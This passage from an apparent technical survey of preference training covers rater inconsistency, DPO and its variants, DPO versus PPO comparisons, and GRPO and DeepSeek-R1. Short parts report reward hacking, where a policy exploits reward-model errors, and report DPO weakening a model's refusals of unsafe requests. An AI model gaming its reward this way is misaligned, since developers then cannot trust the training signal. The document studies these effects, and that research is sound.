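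Those inconsistencies are real, but their meaning is less certain. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent judgements of identical exchanges and decided that in 57 percent of them the rater had no real preference. This figure is weak evidence about labels in general because they selected the cases for being inconsistent, and the classification depends on their own reading of each exchange. Scores can also change when choices do not, since a rater who grades more generously one day will raise both scores in a pair and still prefer the same response.

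In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters scored prompts an average of 13 points lower for harm. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6 percent of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is a bias towards leniency and won't average out. Part of this pattern may arise because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so severe raters would look more reliable even if their judgement were no better.

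The Bradley–Terry model treats a rater who picks A three times in four as having a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this treatment for preferences that depend on context, but argue that the model can't distinguish them from answers with no preference behind them, or from reactions to wording. They also argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistency, because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. They agree that clear differences in quality probably produce stable choices, and they leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. Their cheapest proposal is to show raters a few items twice, which would at least measure the problem.

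### Whether strain changes what raters reward

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress may lead raters to favour replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They have no data from preference raters to support this hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and safety labellers, who see violent and abusive material. Some of these workers may also compare chatbot responses, but public records don't show how many.

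They use simple arithmetic to show why a large dataset wouldn't remove such an effect. If a fraction $f$ of the labels comes from raters under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting reply by $\delta$, the overall chance rises from $p_0$ to

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

With the invented values $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, an even choice becomes 53 to 47, however many labels are collected. A reward model that fits this split exactly scores the comforting reply 0.12 points higher. Policy optimization can then enlarge the difference. At the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective, an extra score of $\Delta r$ multiplies the odds of a response by $e^{\Delta r / \beta}$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value used for the Reddit summaries, the odds would be about 11 times higher, though real training doesn't reach that optimum.

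Shared working conditions would also make the bias harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation between answers within each group is 0.1, their answers provide about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. Comparing raters with each other wouldn't reveal a bias they all shared.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that models affected in this way would be unusually validating in conversations about distress or loneliness, but not on neutral questions. Outsiders can test this on public models, but a positive result would be weak evidence because a company may have designed its chatbot to be comforting or given it standing instructions to comfort users. A stronger test would track whether individual raters increasingly prefer validating responses as they see more distressing material. If their choices stayed stable after accounting for changes in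 topic, model and instructions, the hypothesis would be much less plausible. This test requires each rater's work history, which companies and their vendors rarely release.

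## Direct preference optimization and training without a separate reward model

After collecting comparisons, OpenAI and Anthropic each fitted a reward model and then ran reinforcement learning against it, which takes a lot of compute. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed how to skip both steps. The method, DPO, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with a loss that looks almost the same as a reward model's. This works because the KL-penalized objective has an exact solution.

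### Solving the objective exactly

For one prompt $x$, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\Big[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \Big]$$

Since $r$ equals $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, it can move inside the logarithm, which turns the objective into

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

This is nearly a KL divergence, but the terms in the denominator don't add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)$, gives a proper distribution:

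$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference policy with each response reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$.

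Suppose a prompt has three possible responses:

| Response | Reference | Reward | Weight, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 1 | Weight, β = 0.5 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 10.92 | 0.80 |

Each weight is the reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, and dividing by the sum of the weights (2.79 at $\beta = 1$ and 13.64 at $\beta = 1/2$) gives the policy. At $\beta = 1$, the average reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35 and the KL divergence from the reference is 0.32 nats, so the objective is 1.03. A policy that always chose C would get a reward of 2 but a KL penalty of 1.61, so its objective would be 0.39, lower than the 0.70 of the untrained policy. Halving $\beta$ squares every factor $e^{r/\beta}$, and C then gets most of the probability.

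The formula is older than DPO. Zeng and colleagues connect it to models of choice in which a person gives up some reward to stay close to a default, perhaps because processing information takes effort. The formula can't be applied directly to a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. PPO only approaches $\pi^*$ through many small updates.

### Turning the solution into a loss

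Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around to express the reward in terms of the best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the example at $\beta = 1$, the log ratios for A, B and C are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Adding $\log Z$, which is 1.03, gives back the rewards 0, 1 and 2. That last term is the same for all three responses, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so it cancels:

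$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \Big)$$

Neither the reward nor the sum over all responses appears any more. With the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, each response has what Rafailov and colleagues call an *implicit reward*, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. Making the raters' choices as probable as possible then gives the DPO loss:

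$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l)} \log \sigma\big( \hat r_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_l) \big)$$

This is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of the score. Restricting rewards to this form loses no generality, because adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change how they compare. "Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" proves that exactly one choice of these constants puts any given reward in this form, as long as the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability.

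Training needs only the policy and the reference policy, and it generates no text. The two policies start out identical, so every implicit reward is initially zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, predicting that raters prefer $y_w$ 73 percent of the time requires a log-ratio gap of 10, which means the policy's odds of $y_w$ against $y_l$ must be about 22,000 times the reference policy's. If both responses are 50 tokens long, however, the average change is only 0.1 nats per token.

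### Reading the gradient

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big) \big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big) \Big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the second bracket makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely. The factor in front is the probability that the implicit reward currently assigns to the wrong choice. It starts at 0.5 for every pair. If the policy comes to rank a pair correctly by an implicit reward gap of 2, the factor falls to 0.12, and if it ranks the pair wrongly by the same gap, the factor rises to 0.88. Pairs the policy has already learned therefore have little further effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could cause the model to degenerate.

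### The first experiments

In the first test, models continued film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs and also supplied the true reward, so Rafailov and colleagues could plot reward against KL divergence for 22 training runs. DPO achieved the highest reward at every divergence, higher even than that of PPO trained on the classifier's score. This shows that DPO optimized the objective well, but the test involved no human preferences.

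The second test reused Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit summaries, with a 6-billion-parameter model. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO. PPO's results fell sharply at higher temperatures, but DPO's did not. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the win rates were 36 percent for DPO and 26 percent for PPO.

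People who compared the two methods' summaries preferred DPO's 58 percent of the time. With 272 judgements, the margin of error is about 6 points. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's win rate was 54 percent when the prompt mentioned conciseness and 47 percent when it didn't, so the prompt's wording was enough to change the winner.

The dialogue experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's data. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies beat the dataset's preferred replies, and it did about as well as drawing 128 replies and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. The experiments did not include a proper comparison with PPO. A public PPO model did no better than the base model with any prompt or sampling temperature tried, so the best of 128 replies served as a rough stand-in for PPO.

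### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios, and that difference can grow while both responses become less probable. Suppose the probability of the preferred response falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and that of the rejected response falls from 0.4 to 0.02. The difference grows by 2.3, so the loss falls. However, the total probability of all other responses rises from 20 to 78 percent, even though nobody compared them.

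Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. Earlier work had blamed limited model capacity, long responses or conflicts between training examples. Razin and colleagues ruled these out as necessary causes by training on a single prompt with one-token answers, and it still happened:

| Model | Preferred over | Probability of the preferred answer | Other answers that gained |
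|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |

The last row is harmless because the answer still means the same thing. In the other rows, some of the probability went to answers with the opposite meaning.

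This happens because the model's output layer holds a list of numbers for each token and scores the token by how well that list matches the model's internal state. In an invented example with two numbers per token, for negativity and mildness, "No" is (3, 1), "Never" is (4, 0) and "Yes" is (−3, 1). Training to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the internal state along the difference between them, (−1, 1). The score of "No" changes by $3 \times (-1) + 1 \times 1 = -2$, that of "Never" by −4 and that of "Yes" by +4. "No" rises relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains most. The negativity that "No" and "Never" share cancels out, so the update depends only on how they differ.

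The same effect can undo safety training. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. They prevented the drop by removing the pairs whose two responses produced the most similar internal states in the model. This worked better than adding a term that directly rewards the preferred response.

### Near-certain preferences and the lost KL penalty

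Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, found a different weakness. If raters always prefer one response to another, the fitted score gap is infinite. The best policy then gives the losing response zero probability, however large the weight $\beta$ on the KL penalty is.

Real preferences are rarely that certain, but a dataset can make them look certain. Most pairs get only one label, so the observed preference is always 100 percent. Even with three independent labels per pair, a true preference of 80 percent produces unanimous labels about half the time.

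RLHF trains its reward model on the same data but is less affected, because developers regularize the reward model and keep its scores from becoming infinite. If the gap between scores stops at 3, the best policy at $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds by only about 20. DPO has no separate reward model to stop early, but stopping the policy's training early helps. In an experiment with three responses and one comparison for each pair, DPO always ended up choosing the overall winner, at every setting of the penalty. These were toy problems trained for 18,000 steps, far more than developers would use to train a language model on three comparisons.

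### Responses the data never cover

A fixed dataset also contains no information about responses that appear in none of its pairs. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, illustrate this with three responses, to which the reference policy gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The only comparison prefers the first to the second. A policy with probabilities 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimizes the DPO loss, but 90% of the time it gives a response nobody has judged. The RLHF objective rules this policy out because any response with zero probability under the reference policy must stay at zero. Xu and colleagues conclude that DPO can reach every solution PPO can, plus some bad ones that PPO cannot.

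The proof depends heavily on that zero. A language model gives every response at least some probability, so Rafailov and colleagues' result applies, and almost any policy is the RLHF optimum for *some* reward function. A reward model could also score the unjudged response far too highly without contradicting the comparison. In practice, PPO has an advantage because it applies the KL penalty to responses the policy generates, including those outside the dataset, whereas DPO computes its ratios only for responses in the dataset. In a small simulation by Xu and colleagues, the reward model and DPO both overrated responses outside the dataset. DPO raised the probability of one from 0.11 to 0.23, but PPO kept such responses rare.

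### Variants of the loss

Most variants change one part of the method. In the table, $u$ is the difference between the two log ratios in the DPO loss, before multiplying by $\beta$, and $L_w$ and $L_l$ are the lengths of the two responses in tokens.

| Method | Loss for one example | Needs a reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log \sigma(\beta u)$ | Yes |
| IPO | $\big(u - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ | Yes |
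| KTO | $w(y)\,\big(1 - h(x,y)\big)$, for a single response | Yes |
| SimPO | $-\log \sigma\big(\tfrac{\beta}{L_w}\log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \tfrac{\beta}{L_l}\log \pi_\theta(y_l) - M\big)$ | No |
| ORPO | Supervised loss on $y_w$, plus $\lambda$ times an odds-ratio loss | No |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed **IPO** (identity preference optimization) to fix DPO's problem with near-certain preferences. IPO sets a target of $1/(2\beta)$ for the gap and penalizes overshooting as much as falling short. Starting from a 50/50 policy and a unanimous preference, IPO at $\beta = 1$ raises the winner's probability to 62 percent, while DPO raises it to 100 percent. Like DPO's loss, however, IPO's depends only on the gap, and Razin and colleagues saw likelihood displacement with IPO too.

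**KTO** (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) can train on a thumbs up or down for each response instead of on pairs because, as *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) explains, it maximizes a utility $h$, with a weight $w$, for each response separately. The utility follows the prospect theory of the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, which describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point and usually feel losses more strongly.

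**SimPO** (simple preference optimization) scores a response by its average log probability per token, whereas DPO sums log ratios over tokens. With a sum, raising every token's probability by 1 percent adds about 0.5 nats to a response of 50 tokens but 5 nats to one of 500. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) says that averaging counteracts the bias towards long answers. SimPO's loss also includes a margin $M$ by which the preferred response's score should exceed the other's. SimPO drops the reference policy, which saves memory, but its loss then doesn't measure how far the policy has moved.

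**ORPO** (odds ratio preference optimization) merges supervised fine-tuning and preference training into one stage. The supervised part directly raises the probability of the preferred response. The other part compares the odds of the two responses, where a response of probability $p$ has odds $p/(1-p)$. Razin and colleagues show theoretically that supervised terms like this one reduce displacement, though filtering the data worked better in their refusal experiment.

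*Online DPO* uses the same loss as DPO but collects new preference data during training. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, a judge picks the better one in each pair, and DPO trains the policy on those labels. If the policy starts to favour an answer that was in no earlier pair, that answer soon appears in a comparison. Because people are too slow, the judge is usually a reward model or another language model, which brings back one of the components DPO had removed, a separate model for evaluating responses.

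### When DPO and RLHF agree

DPO and RLHF have the same best policy under certain conditions. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the RLHF objective, which led to a common claim that the two are equivalent. For their best policies to match, the Bradley–Terry loss must have a finite minimum, which it lacks when preferences are unanimous. The comparisons must also cover every response the policy might give, and the policy must be flexible enough to represent the solution. Both methods must also train until they reach it.

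Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that DPO and RLHF still agree when people's preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Both methods then fit the same wrong model and arrive at the same policy, so their agreement isn't evidence that either has captured what people want.

A small example shows what can happen when the flexibility condition does not hold. Suppose a policy can give either a short answer, worth 0, or a long one. Nine in ten of its long answers are correct and worth 1, and the rest are wrong and worth −3. A separate reward model can tell correct long answers from wrong ones, but the policy cannot, so training can only make long answers more or less common overall. Half of the comparisons in the dataset pair the short answer with a correct long answer, and half pair it with a wrong one.

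With $\beta = 1$, RLHF averages the reward over the long answers the policy writes. This average is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-3) = 0.6$, so RLHF multiplies the odds of a long answer by $e^{0.6}$, or 1.8. DPO instead fits the comparisons, in which raters prefer a correct long answer 73 percent of the time and a wrong one 5 percent of the time. These two rates average 39 percent, so DPO multiplies the odds of a long answer by 0.64. The two methods therefore move the same policy in opposite directions, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization.

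If the comparisons came from the policy itself, nine in ten would involve a correct long answer. Raters would then prefer the long answer 66 percent of the time, and DPO would multiply the odds of a long answer by about 2.0, close to the RLHF result. These fresh data largely make up for the policy's limits in this example because the errors that count most are then the ones the policy makes.

### Comparisons of DPO and PPO in 2024

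In early 2024, DPO led many academic benchmarks, but Xu and colleagues noted that ChatGPT and Claude had been trained with methods that use a separate reward model. They suspected that researchers had been using PPO badly, and compared PPO and DPO on the same tasks. *Iterative DPO* in their results is a form of online DPO, which usually uses a learned reward model to pick the preferred responses.

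| Test | Fine-tuned only | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogue, score from an outside reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness on the same safety data | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| Introductory programming problems solved | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Competition programming problems solved (CodeContest) | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

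GPT-4 preferred PPO's dialogue replies to DPO's in 42 percent of cases and DPO's in 30 percent, with the rest tied. In the safety task, DPO at first gave safe responses only 55.4 percent of the time. This rose to 95.8 percent after extra fine-tuning on safe responses and the removal of pairs in which both responses were safe or both unsafe. On CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems, the DPO model wrote meaningless code snippets.

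The programming results are the most striking and probably the least fair to DPO. PPO received a reward for each program that passed the tests, and it could try new programs throughout training. Plain DPO trained on a fixed set of correct and incorrect programs written by other people. Iterative DPO is a better comparison, and on the introductory problems it also used the tests to label its own programs. It still did worse than a model with no preference training, so the choice of data doesn't fully explain DPO's poor results.

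PPO's results depended heavily on its settings, and a poor choice could make it seem not to work. With batches of 64 examples, the model solved only 18.0 percent of the introductory problems, less than half as many as before training. Rescaling the advantages raised this to 38.1 percent, larger batches to 42.3 percent, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained one to 44.4 percent.

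Most comparisons of DPO and PPO change both the algorithm and the training data. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) points out that PPO trains on text from the current policy and DPO on text generated beforehand, so a difference in results could come from either the algorithm or the data. The paper also describes DPO as needing less computing, time and engineering effort, which largely explains why people kept using it.

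Google DeepMind researchers tested whether the data explains the difference between online and offline methods in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). Online methods clearly did better, and neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could account for the gap by itself. Policies trained offline were better than those trained online at telling which of two responses people would prefer, but worse at writing good responses. This complicates the idea that a language model is secretly a reward model, because skill at judging responses did not carry over to writing them.

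### Why fresh comparisons help

Theorists describe the problem in terms of *coverage*, which compares how often a policy gives a response with how often the data source did. If a policy gives an answer 40 percent of the time and the source gave it 1 percent, the ratio is 40, and the dataset has few examples of an answer the policy often gives. Raheja and Pochhi summarize a proof by Yuda Song and colleagues that offline methods such as DPO need reasonable coverage of every policy training might reach, while online reinforcement learning needs it only for the best policy. Song's group also proposed a compromise that keeps the DPO loss on the existing comparisons and measures the KL penalty on newly generated responses, which need no labels.

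Better use of the old data can also relax the requirement. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several policies on separate parts of the dataset and combine them pessimistically, so that a response gets a high probability only if the policies agree on it. In the simplest setting, with a separate probability for every response, their guarantee requires the data to cover only a single policy. DPO without a safeguard can overoptimize its implicit reward much as PPO overoptimizes an explicit one.

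Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why online DPO can work so well without deliberate exploration. If the first batch of comparisons is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the best one. Its responses then resemble the best policy's more closely, so comparing them is more informative and makes the next update more accurate. The error shrinks by a constant factor each round. An offline learner keeps taking its data from the same uninformative source, and halving its error takes four times as many comparisons.

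Let $C$ measure how poorly the initial policy covers the best one, and let $\varepsilon$ be the remaining error in the policy's parameters. Ignoring constant factors, the offline learner needs about $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case, and online DPO needs about $C \log(1/\varepsilon)$. For an error of 0.01, that is $10{,}000\,C$ comparisons against $4.6\,C$. Real savings will be smaller because the first figure is for a deliberately difficult case. But Kim and colleagues also found in experiments on language models that online DPO beat the offline version and kept improving from round to round.

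Their proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the policy belongs to a simple family containing the best one, and that every label comes from the true preferences. The last assumption is the hardest to meet, since online DPO normally relies on an AI judge. If that judge favours long answers, then under the theory training converges just as fast to a policy that writes long answers.

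## DeepSeek-R1 and policy optimization without a value network

DPO removes both the reward model and PPO's value network. Other methods remove only the value network, and still use a reward and sample new responses during training. The best-known model trained this way is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and most of its reward came from automatic checks instead of preferences.

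### Why the value network is a burden

The value network adds a fourth large model to PPO and is hard to train. For a 1,000-token answer, it must make 1,000 predictions with only one score to learn from. Long reasoning makes the training harder, according to DeepSeek's preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A model may follow a wrong approach for several paragraphs, notice the mistake and start again, so the first half of a response can be a poor guide to whether the final answer will be right.

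The closer PPO's setting $\lambda$ is to 1, the less training relies on the value network's predictions, and relying on them less seems to help. Ahmadian and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 on dialogue data and found that the reward was higher the closer $\lambda$ was to 1. DeepSeek's team found that PPO with the usual $\lambda$ of 0.95 did considerably worse on mathematics problems than their own method, but did nearly as well with $\lambda$ set to 1. At that setting, the value network serves only as a baseline, which can be obtained in other ways that use fewer computing resources.

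### Best-of-n and rejection sampling

The simplest alternative, *best-of-n*, works without training the policy: it draws $n$ responses to a prompt, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one.

This changes the distribution of responses by an amount that is easy to calculate. Suppose no two responses have the same score, and let $u$ be the fraction of the policy's responses that score below a given one. All $n$ samples fall below that point with probability $u^n$, so best-of-n makes a response at that point $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. The KL divergence from the original policy is then

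$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$ this is $2.77 - 0.94$, or about 1.8 nats. The very best responses become 16 times as likely, and a median one about 2,000 times less likely. The divergence grows slowly with $n$, reaching 3.9 nats at $n = 128$. Stiennon and colleagues' smaller summarization policy was about 18 nats from its reference, and best-of-n would need roughly 180 million samples per prompt to reach that divergence. A large $n$ also makes it more likely that the chosen response exploits the reward model's errors.

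Best-of-n makes every answer $n$ times as expensive to generate. *Rejection sampling* pays this cost once, during training, by fine-tuning the policy on the winners. Its update follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}} \mid x), \qquad y_{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{y_1, \dots, y_n} r_\phi(x, y_i)$$

Meta trained the chat versions of its Llama 2 models this way in 2023. The earlier rounds of RLHF used only rejection sampling, and the last added PPO. Meta drew the samples from its largest model, which had 70 billion parameters, and also fine-tuned the smaller models on them.

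In mathematics, samples can be filtered by whether the final answer is correct instead of by a reward model's score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared training on samples from the fixed starting model with training on samples from the current policy. The two worked equally well at first, but the current policy's samples were clearly better later in training. Both methods give every correct answer the same weight and discard wrong ones.

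### REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline

Ahmadian and colleagues used all the samples. Their method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Wouter Kool and colleagues had proposed in 2019, draws $k$ responses to a prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big[ R(x, y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R(x, y_j) \Big] \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

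The term in brackets is the advantage, and $R$ is the reward minus the KL penalty. Leaving a response out of its own baseline keeps the baseline independent of that response, so the gradient estimate is still correct on average.

Suppose four responses have rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 1, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the other three. The first response has a baseline of 0.67 and an advantage of 1.33, while the third has a baseline of 1.33 and an advantage of −1.33. The second and fourth each have a baseline of 1 and an advantage of 0.

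RLOO outperformed PPO, DPO and rejection sampling on every dataset and model that Ahmadian and colleagues tested. It was also less sensitive than rejection sampling to noisy rewards and to changes in the KL penalty. They found little need for PPO's clipping, which took effect less than 5 percent of the time.

### Group relative policy optimization

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, keeps the clipping but replaces the value network with a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt. Each response gets one advantage, which all its tokens share:

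$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

For the four responses above, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71.

| Reward | Weight in rejection sampling | Leave-one-out advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.33 | −1.41 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The leave-one-out advantage is always $k/(k-1)$ times the reward's difference from the group's mean, and this factor is 4/3 here. The factor is constant for a fixed group size, so the only substantive difference between the two advantages is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

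GRPO then maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{L_i} \sum_{t=1}^{L_i} \Big[ \min\big(\rho_{i,t} \hat A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_i\big) - \beta\, d_{i,t} \Big]$$

where $L_i$ is the length of response $i$ and $\rho_{i,t}$ is PPO's probability ratio for its $t$-th token. The last term is the KL penalty, which GRPO keeps out of the reward. It uses the estimate $d = q - \log q - 1$, where $q$ is the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one.

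If the current policy gives a token a probability of 0.40 and the reference policy gives it 0.20, $d$ is 0.19. If the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.60 respectively, $d$ is 0.31. PPO's log ratio would be 0.69 for the first token and −0.69 for the second, but $d$ is never negative, and its average is still the KL divergence. DeepSeek's preprint gives another reason for the change, which is that PPO's penalty adds up over the tokens of a response and may discourage long ones.

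*DeepSeekMath* tested GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model with 64 responses per question and a learned reward model. Accuracy rose from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on the harder MATH. When the model answered the same question several times, its most common answer was right more often than before training, but the chance that at least one answer was right did not improve. Training mostly made the model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve.

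### R1-Zero, trained only on automatic checks

DeepSeek first applied GRPO to its 671-billion-parameter base model without supervised fine-tuning, because the team suspected that human examples would limit the kinds of reasoning the model tried. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025; the *Nature* version) describes the resulting model, R1-Zero.

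The reward gave equal weight to whether the final answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. The team didn't use a learned reward model for reasoning because it had seen policies exploit such models in long training runs, and retraining the reward model would have taken a lot of compute.

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses each, and training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million responses. The KL coefficient was only 0.001, and the team replaced the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the policy changed but not how far it could eventually move from the original model.

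During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7 percent. Responses grew much longer, and words associated with checking and backtracking became five to seven times as frequent. In one response, the model wrote "Wait, wait" partway through its algebra, then referred to an "aha moment".

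Guo and colleagues present this as reasoning that emerged from reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gives reasons to doubt part of that account. The base model already wrote passages with "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning, and R1-Zero's responses were not necessarily more accurate when it reflected on its work. Reinforcement learning did make the model much more accurate, but it may have strengthened habits that the model had already picked up from its pretraining data.

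### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed English with Chinese. It also did worse on writing and open-ended questions, which the checks didn't cover. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages.

The first was supervised fine-tuning on a small set of R1-Zero's correct solutions. People rewrote some of these in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. (Guo and colleagues describe this set as thousands of examples, whereas Lambert gives a figure of over 100,000.)

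The second stage was reinforcement learning with automatic checks and an extra reward for the proportion of words in the right language. This reward made responses more readable but slightly reduced performance. The clip limit $\epsilon$ was 10 instead of PPO's usual 0.2, because a lower limit cut off learning from too many tokens.

In the third stage, the team used rejection sampling to collect about 600,000 correct reasoning examples from the new model, added about 200,000 on other subjects, and fine-tuned on both sets. The last stage combined automatic checks with learned preference rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* lists the prompts available for reinforcement learning:

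| Prompts | Number | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Final answer matches the reference answer |
| Programming | 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bug fixes | Program passes the tests |
| Science | 22,000 | Correct multiple-choice option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Automatic check of the answer |
| General helpfulness | 66,000 | Reward model trained on comparisons |
| Harmlessness | 12,000 | Reward model trained on "safe" and "unsafe" labels |

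The team left out mathematical proofs because it was difficult to check them automatically.

DeepSeek-V3, the company's chatbot model, made the helpfulness comparisons in place of human raters. It judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order. The team kept only pairs with a clear winner and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset. The reward model trained on these comparisons scored only the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, while the safety model scored the reasoning as well.

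The final stage used preference rewards only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps. Guo and colleagues explain that longer training on them can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy earns high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. In one of their runs, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains the order differently, saying that preference rewards became workable only once the model's reasoning was solid. Both explanations may be true, but only reward hacking explains why the phase was so short.

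The *Nature* paper reports scores after each stage:

| Test | R1-Zero | First fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning with checks | Second fine-tuning | Final R1 |
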